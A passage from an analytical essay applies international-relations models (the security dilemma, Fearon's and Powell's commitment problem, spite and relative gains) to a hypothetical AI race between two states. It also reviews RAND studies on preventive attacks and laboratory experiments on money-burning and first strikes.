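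Arden will do much worse if it assumes Borea knows Arden is harmless. Jervis gives an example from 1949, when Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that the NATO treaty threatened only aggressors. Acheson suggested that any country that felt threatened should remember the Biblical line about the guilty who flee when nobody is chasing them. If Arden thinks like this, it will see no innocent reason for Borea's project. If it believes a peaceful Borea would have started one only 10% of the time, its confidence that Borea is peaceful falls from 75% to 23%.

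A peaceful state can try to prove its intentions by doing something an aggressor would not. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) finds that such signals can work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. In an AI race, Arden could stop first and wait for Borea to follow.

Great enmity can reverse Kydd's condition. Suppose both states are racing, with the same payoffs as before. A peaceful Arden with an enmity of 1.5 would gain a lot from a mutual halt but suffer badly if Borea kept going, so it should stop first only if it sees at least a 41% chance that Borea will follow. An ambitious Arden with an enmity of 0.5, which plans to restart in secret as soon as Borea stops, has little to fear from losing. It should stop first at a chance of only 7%. If Borea knew this, it would have good reason to distrust Arden's halt.

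Jervis suggests dividing one large exchange into many small ones, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. Arden might pause a single training run for a month, for example, and extend the pause only if Borea paused one too. This should help frightened states most, since the size of the possible loss keeps them from going first. It helps less if a month's lead could decide the race.

In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model of the security dilemma in laboratory experiments and reported strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. This is encouraging evidence that people can send and read such signals, but the participants faced much lower stakes than states do.

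### A race that neither side wants

Two mild rivals can end up racing just because each overestimates the other's enmity. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, suppose Arden and Borea are evenly matched and each has a true enmity of 0.2. Each would pause if the other did. But each believes the other's enmity is 0.6, and a state with an enmity of 0.6 races whatever its rival does. Each therefore expects the other to race, and at an enmity of 0.2 the best reply is to race too. Both race, so each gets an outcome worth 0.765 instead of 0.9, and they face a 15% risk of catastrophe.

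Neither state would discover the mistake by watching the other. Arden expected an implacable enemy to race, so seeing Borea race fits what it already believed. The error changes nothing if true enmity is below 0.10, because both states would pause anyway, or if it is above 0.39, because both would race even if they understood each other perfectly. Misunderstanding matters most between states that are wary of each other but far from hatred, which may well describe most great powers.

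The race can then create enmity that seems to have been there already. Suppose, as before, that Borea's victory is worth 0.8 to Arden if Borea's rule is tolerable and −1 if it leads to domination. If Arden sees a 10% chance of domination, its enmity is 0.38, just low enough that it will pause if Borea does. If Borea's project and some belligerent speeches raise that chance to 15%, Arden's enmity rises to 0.47 and it will race whatever Borea does. Arden's racing then gives Borea new evidence about Arden, which may raise Borea's enmity in the same way.

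A state can also make the opposite mistake and treat an aggressor as if he were only afraid. Jervis thought that British leaders in the 1930s relied too heavily on the lesson of the First World War. They treated Hitler as a nervous statesman with limited grievances, and their attempts to reassure him helped bring about the war that devastated Europe.

Which mistake is worse depends on enmity. In the Roussel model, with enmity at 0.2, Arden loses about 0.03 if it pauses while Borea races, and about 0.06 if it races when Borea would have paused. In the example with a lasting halt, with enmity at 1.5, it loses 0.475 from the first mistake and only 0.1 from the second. A government that fears its rival that much has good reason to assume the rival will race, and if it races on that assumption, it gives the rival a reason to do the same.

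## Why a side that expects to lose might attack first

Arden and Borea could go to war even after clearing up every misunderstanding. If both know that Borea will soon be much stronger, Arden has a reason to fight now. Borea can honestly say that it means no harm, but it can't guarantee how it will behave once Arden can no longer resist.

### A promise the stronger side won't keep

War destroys things, so there is usually a way to divide the stakes that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, identifies the commitment problem as one reason rational states sometimes miss such deals. No court or police force can hold a state to a bargain, so the bargain lasts only as long as both sides want to keep it.

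In Fearon's model, a rising state makes a demand in every period, and a declining state either accepts it or fights. Once the rising state has grown stronger, it will demand as much as the declining state would give up to avoid a war. To compensate, it can offer to concede everything in the first period, while it is still weak. But if the declining state's later losses are large enough, this concession doesn't make up for them, and it attacks.

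Fearon says that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, so it may attack even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Unlike states in the security dilemma, which misread their rivals, both states in the model know each other's motives perfectly, and both would like to avoid the losses of war.

Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared that a growing Russia would soon push harder in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany much more willing to risk war, though he doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself.

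### How big the shift has to be

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how far power must shift before a deal becomes impossible. Let Δ be the rise in the growing state's chance of winning a war, and *d* the share of the stakes that a war would destroy. If both states care enough about the future, the declining one attacks when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

Suppose Arden has a 60% chance of winning a war against Borea today, and the war would destroy 20% of everything at stake. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to Arden and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to Borea, so both would prefer an equal split. But suppose Borea's chance of winning will soon rise from 40% to 80%. Borea could then get 0.64 by fighting and would no longer settle for half. Arden could keep only 0.36, which is less than the 0.48 it would get by attacking now. If Borea's chance were going to rise only to 60%, Arden could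 keep 0.52 and would stay at peace. Arden does better to attack now if Borea's chance will rise by more than 25 percentage points.

Fearon's version is more pessimistic because it treats the damage from war as a loss that a state suffers only once. A very patient state would then fight to prevent almost any lasting decline. Powell's assumption that war does permanent damage fits a war between nuclear powers better.

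In Powell's version, no shift in power can justify a war that destroys half of what is at stake. Even if Arden were certain to win now and certain to lose later, Borea would leave it something later to avoid a destructive war. AI could weaken this reason for Arden not to attack in two ways. First, a superintelligence might let Borea disarm Arden without much destruction, and Borea would then have no reason to leave Arden anything extra. If we change the example so that a later war destroys nothing, a shift of 12 points is enough to make Arden attack. Second, defeat could be worse than getting nothing, the worst outcome for a loser in Powell's model.

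The same mechanism can operate within a single crisis if striking first gives a big advantage. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Powell points out that a state that waits gives its rival the advantage of surprise, which shifts power to that rival. If war would destroy 20% of what the two sides are fighting over, peace breaks down when attacking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. Fearon doubts that this alone has caused many wars. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, but they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons.

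### When an attack is better than yielding

Neither model includes a rival's aligned AI or the death of everyone, but the enmity scale can. Suppose Arden's attack stops Borea's project with probability *a*, leaving a world in which nobody builds the AI, worth *h*. If the attack fails, Borea carries on. In either case, there is a probability *n* that the fighting escalates into general destruction, which is worth 0, like catastrophe. Attacking is then worth

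(1 − *n*)(*ah* + (1 − *a*)*Y*),

where *Y* = *q*(1 − *e*) is the value of yielding, and *q* is again the chance that Borea, left alone, succeeds safely. The table gives the highest chance of general destruction that Arden should accept if *h* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.8.

| Enmity (*e*) | Attack has a 10% chance of success | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | never attack | never attack | never attack |
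| 0.5 | 2% | 11% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 18% | 52% | 66% |
| 0.9 | 34% | 72% | 83% |
| 1 | any chance short of certainty | any chance short of certainty | any chance short of certainty |
| 1.5 | even certain destruction | even certain destruction | even certain destruction |

If Arden's enmity is below 0.375, it would rather let Borea carry on than live in a world without the AI, so even an attack that did no other harm would be a mistake. At an enmity of 0.8, yielding is worth 0.16 to Arden, while an attack with a 50% chance of success and no risk of escalation is worth 0.33. Arden should therefore attack unless the chance of escalation to general destruction is above about 52%. At an enmity of 1.5, yielding is worth −0.4, so Arden prefers even certain destruction to yielding.

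Attacking appeals mainly to the side that expects to lose the race, since Arden can usually race instead. Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of success and a 20% chance of escalating, while a race carries a 30% risk of catastrophe. At an enmity of 0.8, attacking is worth 0.26. Racing is worth 0.42 if the two sides are evenly matched, but only 0.20 if Arden has a 10% chance of winning. Arden should attack if its chance of winning the race is below about 22%. At an enmity of 1.5, that threshold rises to about 37%, so a more hostile state would attack even with a better chance of winning the race.

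An agreed halt worth the same 0.5 would be better than any of these attacks, since even a perfectly successful attack only leads to the same world. Arden has a reason to attack only if it can't get such a halt or doesn't believe Borea would keep to it.

### What retaliation can't deter

At an enmity of 0.8, Arden would rather lose the race than fight a general nuclear war, so Borea can protect its project by convincing Arden that a strike would probably end in one. At 1.5, the threat of nuclear retaliation doesn't deter Arden, because Arden prefers that war to Borea's victory.

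If Arden's enmity is even slightly above 1, it prefers an attack with no hope of stopping Borea to yielding, provided the attack might escalate. Borea then gains nothing by proving that its data centres can survive a strike. If Arden's enmity is above about 1.6, it would rather see its 50% attack escalate than take the chance that the attack fails and Borea wins.

A real nuclear war probably wouldn't kill everyone, so the dividing line needn't be exactly at 1. Suppose Arden's enmity is 0.8 and its leaders think survivors would rebuild a world worth 0.2 to them. That is more than the 0.16 they expect from yielding, so the threat of nuclear war wouldn't stop them. Leaders who care mainly about their own citizens might be deterred, because those citizens would be the main targets in a war but might live through Borea's rule.

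In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, describes three ways to prevent an attack. A state can make attacks likely to fail, for instance by hardening or hiding its facilities. It can threaten to retaliate. Or it can reassure its rival and reward it for holding back, perhaps by being more open or sharing technology.

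At an enmity of 0.8, any of these might work. If hardening cuts the attack's chance of success from 50% to 10%, the chance of destruction that Arden will accept falls from 52% to 18%. If reassurance lowers Arden's enmity to 0.5, it falls to 11%. Above an enmity of 1, only reassurance is left, and it has to bring enmity below 1 before the other two begin to work again. (Demonstrations of restraint are one possible form of reassurance.)

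Retaliation also requires Borea to know who attacked it. Mueller notes that everyone would see a large military strike, but a cyberattack or sabotage might never be traced to the state responsible. Covert attacks may therefore tempt even states that fear nuclear war.

### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect the loser

In the same collection, Fearon argues that AI won't end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. A state that wanted to disarm a rival would have to destroy nearly all of its weapons at once, and it couldn't rehearse the attack under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect critical systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. A state trying to build a perfect missile shield would face similar problems. Fearon concludes that even a state with an enormous economic and military lead couldn't safely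 invade a nuclear peer.

If Fearon is right, Arden has less reason to attack and more to fear from attacking. Arden's missiles would still protect it from conquest after Borea built its AI, so Arden's enmity should be lower. Anyone who argues for attacking because nuclear weapons are about to become useless has to explain why countermeasures would fail against a superintelligence nobody has seen.

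Mueller replies that leaders act on what they believe. If Arden's generals think Borea will soon be able to disarm Arden with a first strike, they may attack even if such a strike is impossible. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state in this position could feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first".

Both arguments can be true, and together they suggest that much of the danger comes from a mistake that good technical advice could correct. But Rendall and colleagues caution that we may be no better at predicting whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power than gorillas would be at predicting how humans could defeat them. A cautious general might treat that uncertainty as a reason to act early.

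Sarah Kreps argues in the collection that the long period of ambiguity before AGI is the main source of danger, and that a faster and more open race could be more stable. Openness should reduce misperception, but it wouldn't solve the commitment problem, since the states in Fearon's and Powell's models go to war even though they know everything about each other. Brundage thinks that speed itself is dangerous, and Powell's result gives this view some support, since it shows that large shifts in power are most likely to cause war when they are rapid.

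### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of attack could keep the peace. Under their proposal, "mutual assured AI malfunction" (named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction), a state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first covertly and perhaps eventually with strikes on data centres. That expectation would deter each side from making such a bid.

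The arrangement works only if attacks are reliable and unlikely to escalate. If sabotage has a 90% chance of success and a 5% chance of leading to general destruction, Arden would prefer sabotage to yielding whenever its enmity is above about 0.41. Many ordinary rivals could be that hostile, and Borea would have reason to take the threat seriously.

Writing for RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assess the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A follow-up essay by one of the three, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that the basic threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack.

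These objections are strong for ordinary rivals. If a state's best available attack has only a 10% chance of success and a 20% chance of ending in general destruction, attacking beats yielding only if enmity exceeds about 0.82. But the objections are much weaker for a state that thinks defeat is worse than death. Such a state could carry out a threat that looks irrational to everyone else, and its rival might not realize that it would until too late.

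The lack of a clear threshold is a problem however hostile the two sides are. A nuclear attack is easy to recognize, but AI progress can consist of many small improvements. Borea might take another step because the last one brought no response, and Arden might attack a project that was still years from success.

A leading state may have its own reason to attack. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how automated AI research could turn a small lead into a large one. The leader could use that lead to interfere with its rivals' AI projects before building a military advantage. If Arden expects this, it has to worry that Borea will soon interfere with its projects, as well as that Borea will eventually win.

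### How likely an attack is

In the most systematic estimate of the danger, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) worked through three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They found that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

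The second conclusion makes sense in Powell's terms. A state that has just built the first AGI is at the height of its power and can expect to decline as others catch up. It may also be better able to attack than a state that is behind. But the United States was in a similar position from 1945 to 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons, and it did not attack the Soviet Union.

Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the RAND version's four variables in *Import AI 430*: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well preventive action would work, what losses it would cause, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. The second and third correspond roughly to *a* and *n* in the calculation above, while the other two affect how bad yielding would be. Clark also quotes the finding that the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military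 advantages, especially if they expect these changes to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last.

According to another passage that Clark quotes, leaders might gamble on war if they expected AGI to leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction, and if they thought they could attack without starting a general war that might bring the same fate. The second condition is stricter than it needs to be. If defeat and general war are equally bad, *e* is 1, and an attack can be rational even if it has a 90% chance of starting a general war. If *e* is above 1, leaders needn't expect to avoid a general war at all.

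Some evidence suggests that such beliefs change what people recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government on responding to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first mover an advantage favoured more aggressive responses, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. An exercise has no real casualties, so it probably overstates how boldly people would act. It still suggests that believing in a decisive lead would also leave less time to reconsider.

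According to Clark, government advisers who teach leaders how powerful AI could become might help them prepare, but might also give them the beliefs that make an attack most likely. Rendall and colleagues think officials will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now. This makes them less likely to start a preventive war, but it could also make them careless about losing control of AI.

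That protection may already be weakening. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a September report in which Jacob Stokes raises the possibility of striking Chinese data centres to stop China from reaching AGI. Stokes is less eager than the headline suggests. A French article on the same report, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes him warning that this would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

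Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless, and they doubt that cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might take that risk again rather than let its rival gain a decisive advantage. This would be most likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, also applies Fearon's theory to AI but reaches a more pessimistic conclusion than Burdette and Demelash do. It argues that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, mainly because of the commitment problem.

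The disagreement is partly about timing. A low probability of attack is plausible today, when nobody can say when power will shift. Powell's condition implies that a sudden, visible jump in power would be much more dangerous, and nobody has experienced one on this scale.

Some remedies don't depend on predicting whether the losing side would attack. The RAND passages that Clark quotes recommend spreading AI development across hardened and redundant data centres, so that a few strikes couldn't end it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI systems more resilient and prepare defences against an adversary's military AI. They present this as a way to avoid disaster whichever side leads, without trying to win the race or slow it down. If it worked, coming second would be more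 bearable. To a state that fears defeat more than its own destruction, that matters more than whether its rival's data centres are protected.

### The Chinese bomb

The United States and the Soviet Union both considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s. They had reason to fear Mao, who might be impossible to deter if he meant what he had said in Moscow in 1957. He had said that if a nuclear war killed half of humanity, the other half would survive, imperialism would be gone and the whole world would become socialist.

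In July 1963, President Kennedy told Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate a ban on most nuclear tests, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials continued to study military options, but a State Department analyst, Robert Johnson, argued that a small Chinese arsenal would do little to change the balance of power and didn't justify the risks of an attack. China could also rebuild whatever the Americans destroyed.

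In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American strike on China's nuclear facilities. They preferred to let China carry out its first nuclear test, which it did a month later. The Americans had expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium from a plant they thought was not yet ready. A strike on the wrong plant could have started a war without stopping the bomb.

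The Soviet Union came closer to attacking. After Chinese and Soviet troops fought over a border island in March 1969, Soviet officials hinted at a strike on China's nuclear sites. In August, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to such a strike. The Nixon administration made clear that it opposed a major war between the two countries. China by then had a hydrogen bomb and a few missiles, and a strike could have drawn the Soviet Union into a long land war. The Soviet and Chinese premiers met at Beijing airport in September, and border talks began in October. Historians disagree about whether the Soviet Union meant to attack or only wanted to frighten China into negotiating.

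Both governments had reasons to doubt that an attack would succeed and to fear what would follow. The Americans also decided they could live with a Chinese bomb. That made yielding worth nearly as much to them as stopping China, so even a successful strike would have gained them little. The case therefore supports Burdette and Demelash's low estimate for rivals who think they can survive coming second. It provides much less evidence about a state that expects to lose everything.

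China promised never to use nuclear weapons first and kept its arsenal small for decades. Washington could wait to find out whether Mao was as reckless as he sounded, because it would still have had thousands of warheads to deter him. If Borea's AI could disarm Arden, Arden would have to judge Borea's intentions before it could see how Borea behaved with that power.

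## Spite, threats and the room for a deal

Arden may rank Borea's victory below extinction because it is terrified of Borea or because it hates Borea. If its enmity is the same either way, it should accept the same risks. The motive matters when the two sides try to make a deal. Borea can offer safety to a frightened Arden, but safety would not satisfy a spiteful Arden, which objects to Borea's success itself.

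### Telling spite from dread

A simple way to tell fear from spite is to ask whether Arden would still object to Borea's victory if Arden's own people were certain to be safe and free. A spiteful government would, but a frightened one would have little reason left to object.

Suppose a spiteful Arden subtracts α times Borea's payoff from its own. If Borea wins, Borea gets 1 and Arden's people get a life worth *L*, so Borea's victory is worth *L* − α to Arden. Extinction is worth 0 to both, so Arden prefers extinction whenever α is greater than *L*.

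Suppose a frightened Arden has no spite and expects life under Borea to be worth −0.2. A spiteful Arden has an α of 0.5 and expects a fairly decent life, worth 0.3. Both value Borea's victory at −0.2. If Borea could guarantee a life worth 0.4, the frightened Arden would prefer defeat to extinction. For the spiteful Arden, defeat would still be worth −0.1, and it would need a guaranteed life worth more than 0.5 to prefer defeat. If α were 1 or more, no guarantee would be enough, because life under Borea would have to be better than life under Arden's own AI.

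The test can mislead, because someone who thinks Borea's rule would endanger souls, or who worries about people in third countries, may still object without spite. A frightened government may also turn down every real guarantee because it believes none of them, which looks like spite from outside. It also helps to ask whether Arden would give up something of its own just to make Borea poorer, even if Borea could never threaten anyone again.

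### How spite narrows the range of deals

Suppose Arden and Borea are dividing a prize worth 1, such as control over the world's computing power. If they fight, Arden wins the whole prize with probability *p*, and the war does damage worth *c* to each side. Arden expects to get *p* − *c* from fighting, so it will accept any share of at least that much. Borea expects 1 − *p* − *c*, so it will accept any deal that leaves Arden with at most *p* + *c*. The range of deals that both prefer to war is 2*c* wide. With even odds and *c* = 0.1, Arden's share can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6.

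Now let each side subtract α times the other's payoff from its own. A share of *x* is worth *x* − α(1 − *x*) to Arden, and war is worth (*p* − *c*) − α(1 − *p* − *c*). Arden prefers the deal if *x* is at least

*p* − *c*(1 − α)/(1 + α).

By the same reasoning, Borea accepts any *x* up to *p* + *c*(1 − α)/(1 + α), so the range is now

2*c*(1 − α)/(1 + α)

wide. It shrinks for two reasons. War seems cheaper, because the damage to Borea partly makes up for the damage to Arden. Concessions also hurt more, because Arden loses something and then has to watch Borea enjoy it.

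| Spite (α) | Width of the range if both sides are spiteful | Width if only Arden is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 |

(The cost of war is 0.1 to each side.)

Between ordinary rivals, a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. When both sides have an α of 1, the war's destructiveness makes no difference, because each side's pleasure in the other's losses fully offsets its own losses. Two such rivals would gain nothing from a deal even if a court could enforce it, whereas states that fight over shifts in power would both welcome an enforceable deal.

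If only Arden is spiteful, the range is 2*c*/(1 + α) wide, which is never zero. Borea can still secure peace, but it has to concede more. At even odds, an Arden without spite would accept as little as 0.4 of the prize, while one with an α of 1 would need at least 0.5. An Arden without spite therefore has a reason to seem spiteful.

### Relative gains

Political scientists argued about something close to α in the 1980s and 1990s. Liberal theorists thought that states mostly care how much they gain from cooperation, while realists thought that they also care whether a rival gains more. In 1988 the realist Joseph Grieco wrote the realist view as a formula, in which a state takes its own payoff and subtracts *k* times the amount by which its rival's payoff is larger.

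Grieco's *k* converts to an α of *k*/(1 + *k*), so a *k* of 1 gives an α of 0.5 and a *k* of 4 gives an α of 0.8. α stays below 1 however large *k* gets, and would reach 1 only if a state cared about nothing except the gap. Grieco's states can therefore always find some deal that beats war, though at a *k* of 4 and a cost of 0.1 the range of such deals is only about 0.02 wide.

But Grieco's states act out of a form of dread, not hatred, because they worry that a partner who gains more today will be a stronger enemy tomorrow. In his 1991 article *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell showed that states which care only about their own gains will still act as if the gap between their gains and a rival's mattered when they would lose little enough by fighting that war is a real option. When they would lose too much for war to be worth considering, the same states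 can cooperate. Such a state would pass the test above, because it would stop minding Borea's gains once nobody could use them against it.

*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) found that a concern for relative gains hinders cooperation between two states but matters much less among several. When there are several competitors, Arden falls behind the others if it accepts a loss to hurt Borea. Cooperation is therefore hardest in an AI race with only two serious contenders.

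### Paying to hurt strangers

Economists have tested for spite by letting people give up money to hurt someone else. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, neither gets anything, so a selfish player should accept any offer above zero.

*Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments* (Levine, 1998) reanalysed games that Alvin Roth and colleagues had run in four countries, mostly with about $10 at stake. In the last of ten rounds, players accepted every demand for around $5. They rejected 18% of demands for around $6 and 35% of demands for around $7 or more. Someone who rejects a $7 demand gives up $3 to take $7 away from a stranger. If spite is the only reason, α must be at least 0.43.

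To fit these results, Levine divided people into three types. About 20% had an α of 0.9, and 52% had an α of 0.22. The remaining 28% were altruists who valued another person's dollar at 29 cents. He estimated the 29 cents from a different game, in which some players gave money away on the final move. Two people of the most spiteful type, with an α of 0.9, would have almost no room to bargain.

Fixed amounts of spite didn't fit the data, because people spiteful enough to reject so many offers should also have made greedier demands. Levine therefore let each person's attitude depend on what they believed about the other player. With his numbers, someone whose α is normally 0.22 has an α of about 0.43 towards a person they believe to be one of the most spiteful, and even altruists become slightly spiteful towards that person. If leaders are anything like this, they will be somewhat more spiteful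 towards a rival with a reputation for spite.

Taken literally, Levine's estimates imply that 72% of people would rather a stranger had less money, which is hard to believe. In 1999, Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt offered a less spiteful explanation, supposing that people dislike having less than others and, more mildly, dislike having more. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* recounts that they fitted this theory to earlier ultimatum games by assuming that the dislike of being behind has a strength of 0, 0.5, 1 or 4. A person at 0.5 rejects offers below 25% of the money, and a person at 4 rejects offers below 44%, but nobody rejects an equal split. A leader with these feelings might wreck a treaty that left Borea ahead but be willing to sign an equal one, whereas a spiteful leader would want Borea to have less even under an equal treaty.

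Other experiments let people destroy each other's money directly. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, put 116 people into groups of four and had them place bets. Two players in each group received extra money because their surnames came first in the alphabet. Everyone could then pay between 2 and 25 pence to destroy a pound of someone else's winnings. In the main sessions 62.5% did so, and the average player had nearly half of their money destroyed. The richest players had the most destroyed, which suggests resentment of the undeserved gifts played a part.

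To remove that motive, the experiment in *The pleasure of being nasty* (Abbink and Sadrieh, 2008) gave both players money on equal terms and let each destroy the other's. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026), a review of such games, reports a destruction rate of 8.5% when victims could see what had happened and nearly 40% when random losses could hide the destruction. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) found destruction in about 30% of cases across 95 studies with 24,086 participants.

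### Fear in the laboratory

Those figures may overstate spite, because in most of these games both players can destroy the other's money, and a peaceful person may do so because they expect the other to. Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025), in *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, separated the motives. They asked 300 students whether they would burn half of a partner's money if the partner had burned theirs, and whether they would if the partner hadn't. In another round, the students could burn the money of a richer partner who couldn't harm them. Burning was free, so even slight spite should have shown.

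Only 1.7% burned every time, while 45% burned only in response to burning, 6% burned to even out the amounts, and 45% never burned. Cover made no significant difference in this experiment, which was large enough that it would very probably have detected an effect as big as the one in earlier work.

First-strike experiments show the same thing more starkly. *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) describes a game in which a player can pay to wipe out a partner's earnings and ability to strike back. According to Jeon and Mago, 77.8% of pairs or players (depending on the measure) saw destruction when both players could strike, and nobody struck when only one could. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune et al., 2017) describes an earlier experiment in which almost half of the players attacked when both could, but only one person in 26 did when the other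 player was harmless. In the paper's own version, where players had less to lose, 19.3% attacked.

Some people hurt others who can't hurt them. Jeon and Mago cite two experiments in which 11% and 15.5% of players destroyed a helpless partner's money. Sanjaya (2023) reviews 46 studies in *Antisocial behavior in experiments* and identifies pure spite and the wish to reduce inequality as the two main motives. *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness* reports that when harm is free and secret, most people are either consistently spiteful or consistently not. Most likely, a minority of people are spiteful, and a much larger number are afraid of meeting someone who is.

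### Whether any of this applies to states

There is a good case that these laboratory results don't apply to a choice about extinction. The players risked only a few dollars, and the estimates give implausible results at larger stakes. By the formula above, someone with an α of 0.43 should prefer human extinction to a defeat that left their own people with lives worth 0.3. A student's refusal of $3 in a laboratory is not evidence of that preference. Levine warned that his model, in which every extra dollar counts the same, would be unsuitable for large stakes.

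States also decide differently from students at computer screens. In *Nastiness in Groups* (Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues, 2024), Slovak students could pay to reduce a stranger's earnings. When they decided alone, 4% did so. The figure rose to 13% when each voted in secret and a computer picked one vote to stand for a group of three, but was only 2% when the three had to talk it over and agree. A cabinet that argues openly may restrain a spiteful member, while a chain of officials who each feel that somebody else is responsible may embolden one.

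Laboratory experiments could also make people look less spiteful than real enemies are, because the players are strangers with no history. Mifune and colleagues sorted players by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and players attacked their own group exactly as often as the other. But Jeon and Mago describe a study in Indonesia in which people who had lived through the long conflict in Aceh were more likely to destroy a partner's money, especially if the partner belonged to the other ethnic group.

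So the percentages are close to useless for predicting what a government would do, and no one could infer a particular leader's motives from an average anyway. The experiments are more useful as a warning against misreading motives. Observers who saw only the attacks in the first-strike games would have concluded that a large share of the players were vicious, but nearly all of those players would have left a harmless partner alone. An official who sees Borea behaving viciously should consider whether it is acting out of fear before deciding that no offer could satisfy it.

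### The uses of seeming to prefer catastrophe

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up choices. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer could make a binding bet with a third party that they won't pay more than $16,000, and lose $5,000 if they do. A seller who knows about the bet has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. A preference for catastrophe works like the bet because it makes a ruinous threat believable, and a rival can't easily check whether the preference is real.

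Suppose Arden's enmity is only 0.6. Borea has an 80% chance of succeeding safely if Arden leaves it alone, so yielding is worth 0.32 to Arden. A mutual halt would be worth 0.5 to each side, but Borea prefers to carry on because that is worth 0.8 to it. Arden threatens a clumsy attack that has a 10% chance of stopping Borea's project and a 60% chance of causing general destruction.

If Borea believed the threat, carrying on would be worth only 0.31 to it, and it would accept the halt. But attacking is worth only 0.14 to Arden, less than yielding, so Borea has no reason to believe the threat if Arden is honest about its preferences. The threat would be credible if Arden's enmity were above about 0.96. By passing itself off as such a state, Arden gets 0.5 instead of 0.32. It doesn't have to convince Borea fully, because Borea should give way if it sees more than a 61% chance that Arden would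 carry out the threat.

Schelling's other answer to the problem of threats too terrible to carry out was brinkmanship, which means threatening a risk of disaster instead of disaster itself. He compared it to two climbers roped together, one of whom frightens the other by moving closer to the edge. The threat is credible because a sane climber who would never jump might still slip. In the example, an honest Arden could credibly threaten an attack with up to a 5% risk of general destruction, but carrying on would still be worth 0.73 to Borea, so Borea would ignore the threat. Brinkmanship favours the side that can tolerate more risk, and a state with an enmity above 1 will tolerate any risk when its only alternative is to yield. A reputation for that much enmity is therefore the best one to have in such a contest, even if it is false.

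Uncertainty about a rival's strength can be enough to deter an attack. In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) had pairs of players buy "rockets" and decide whether to strike. A player who struck with fewer rockets than their partner destroyed only themselves. Players struck much less often when they couldn't see how many rockets their partner had. Abbink and colleagues note that a player may hold back because the partner could be well armed, even if the partner has no rockets. Uncertainty about a rival's resolve should deter in a similar way, although the experiment didn't test this.

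The trick works best when only one side uses it. If Arden and Borea both claim an α above 1 and refuse any deal that a state with that α would refuse, they will reach no deal, even though the range of deals both would really accept is 0.2 wide.

### Reading what leaders say

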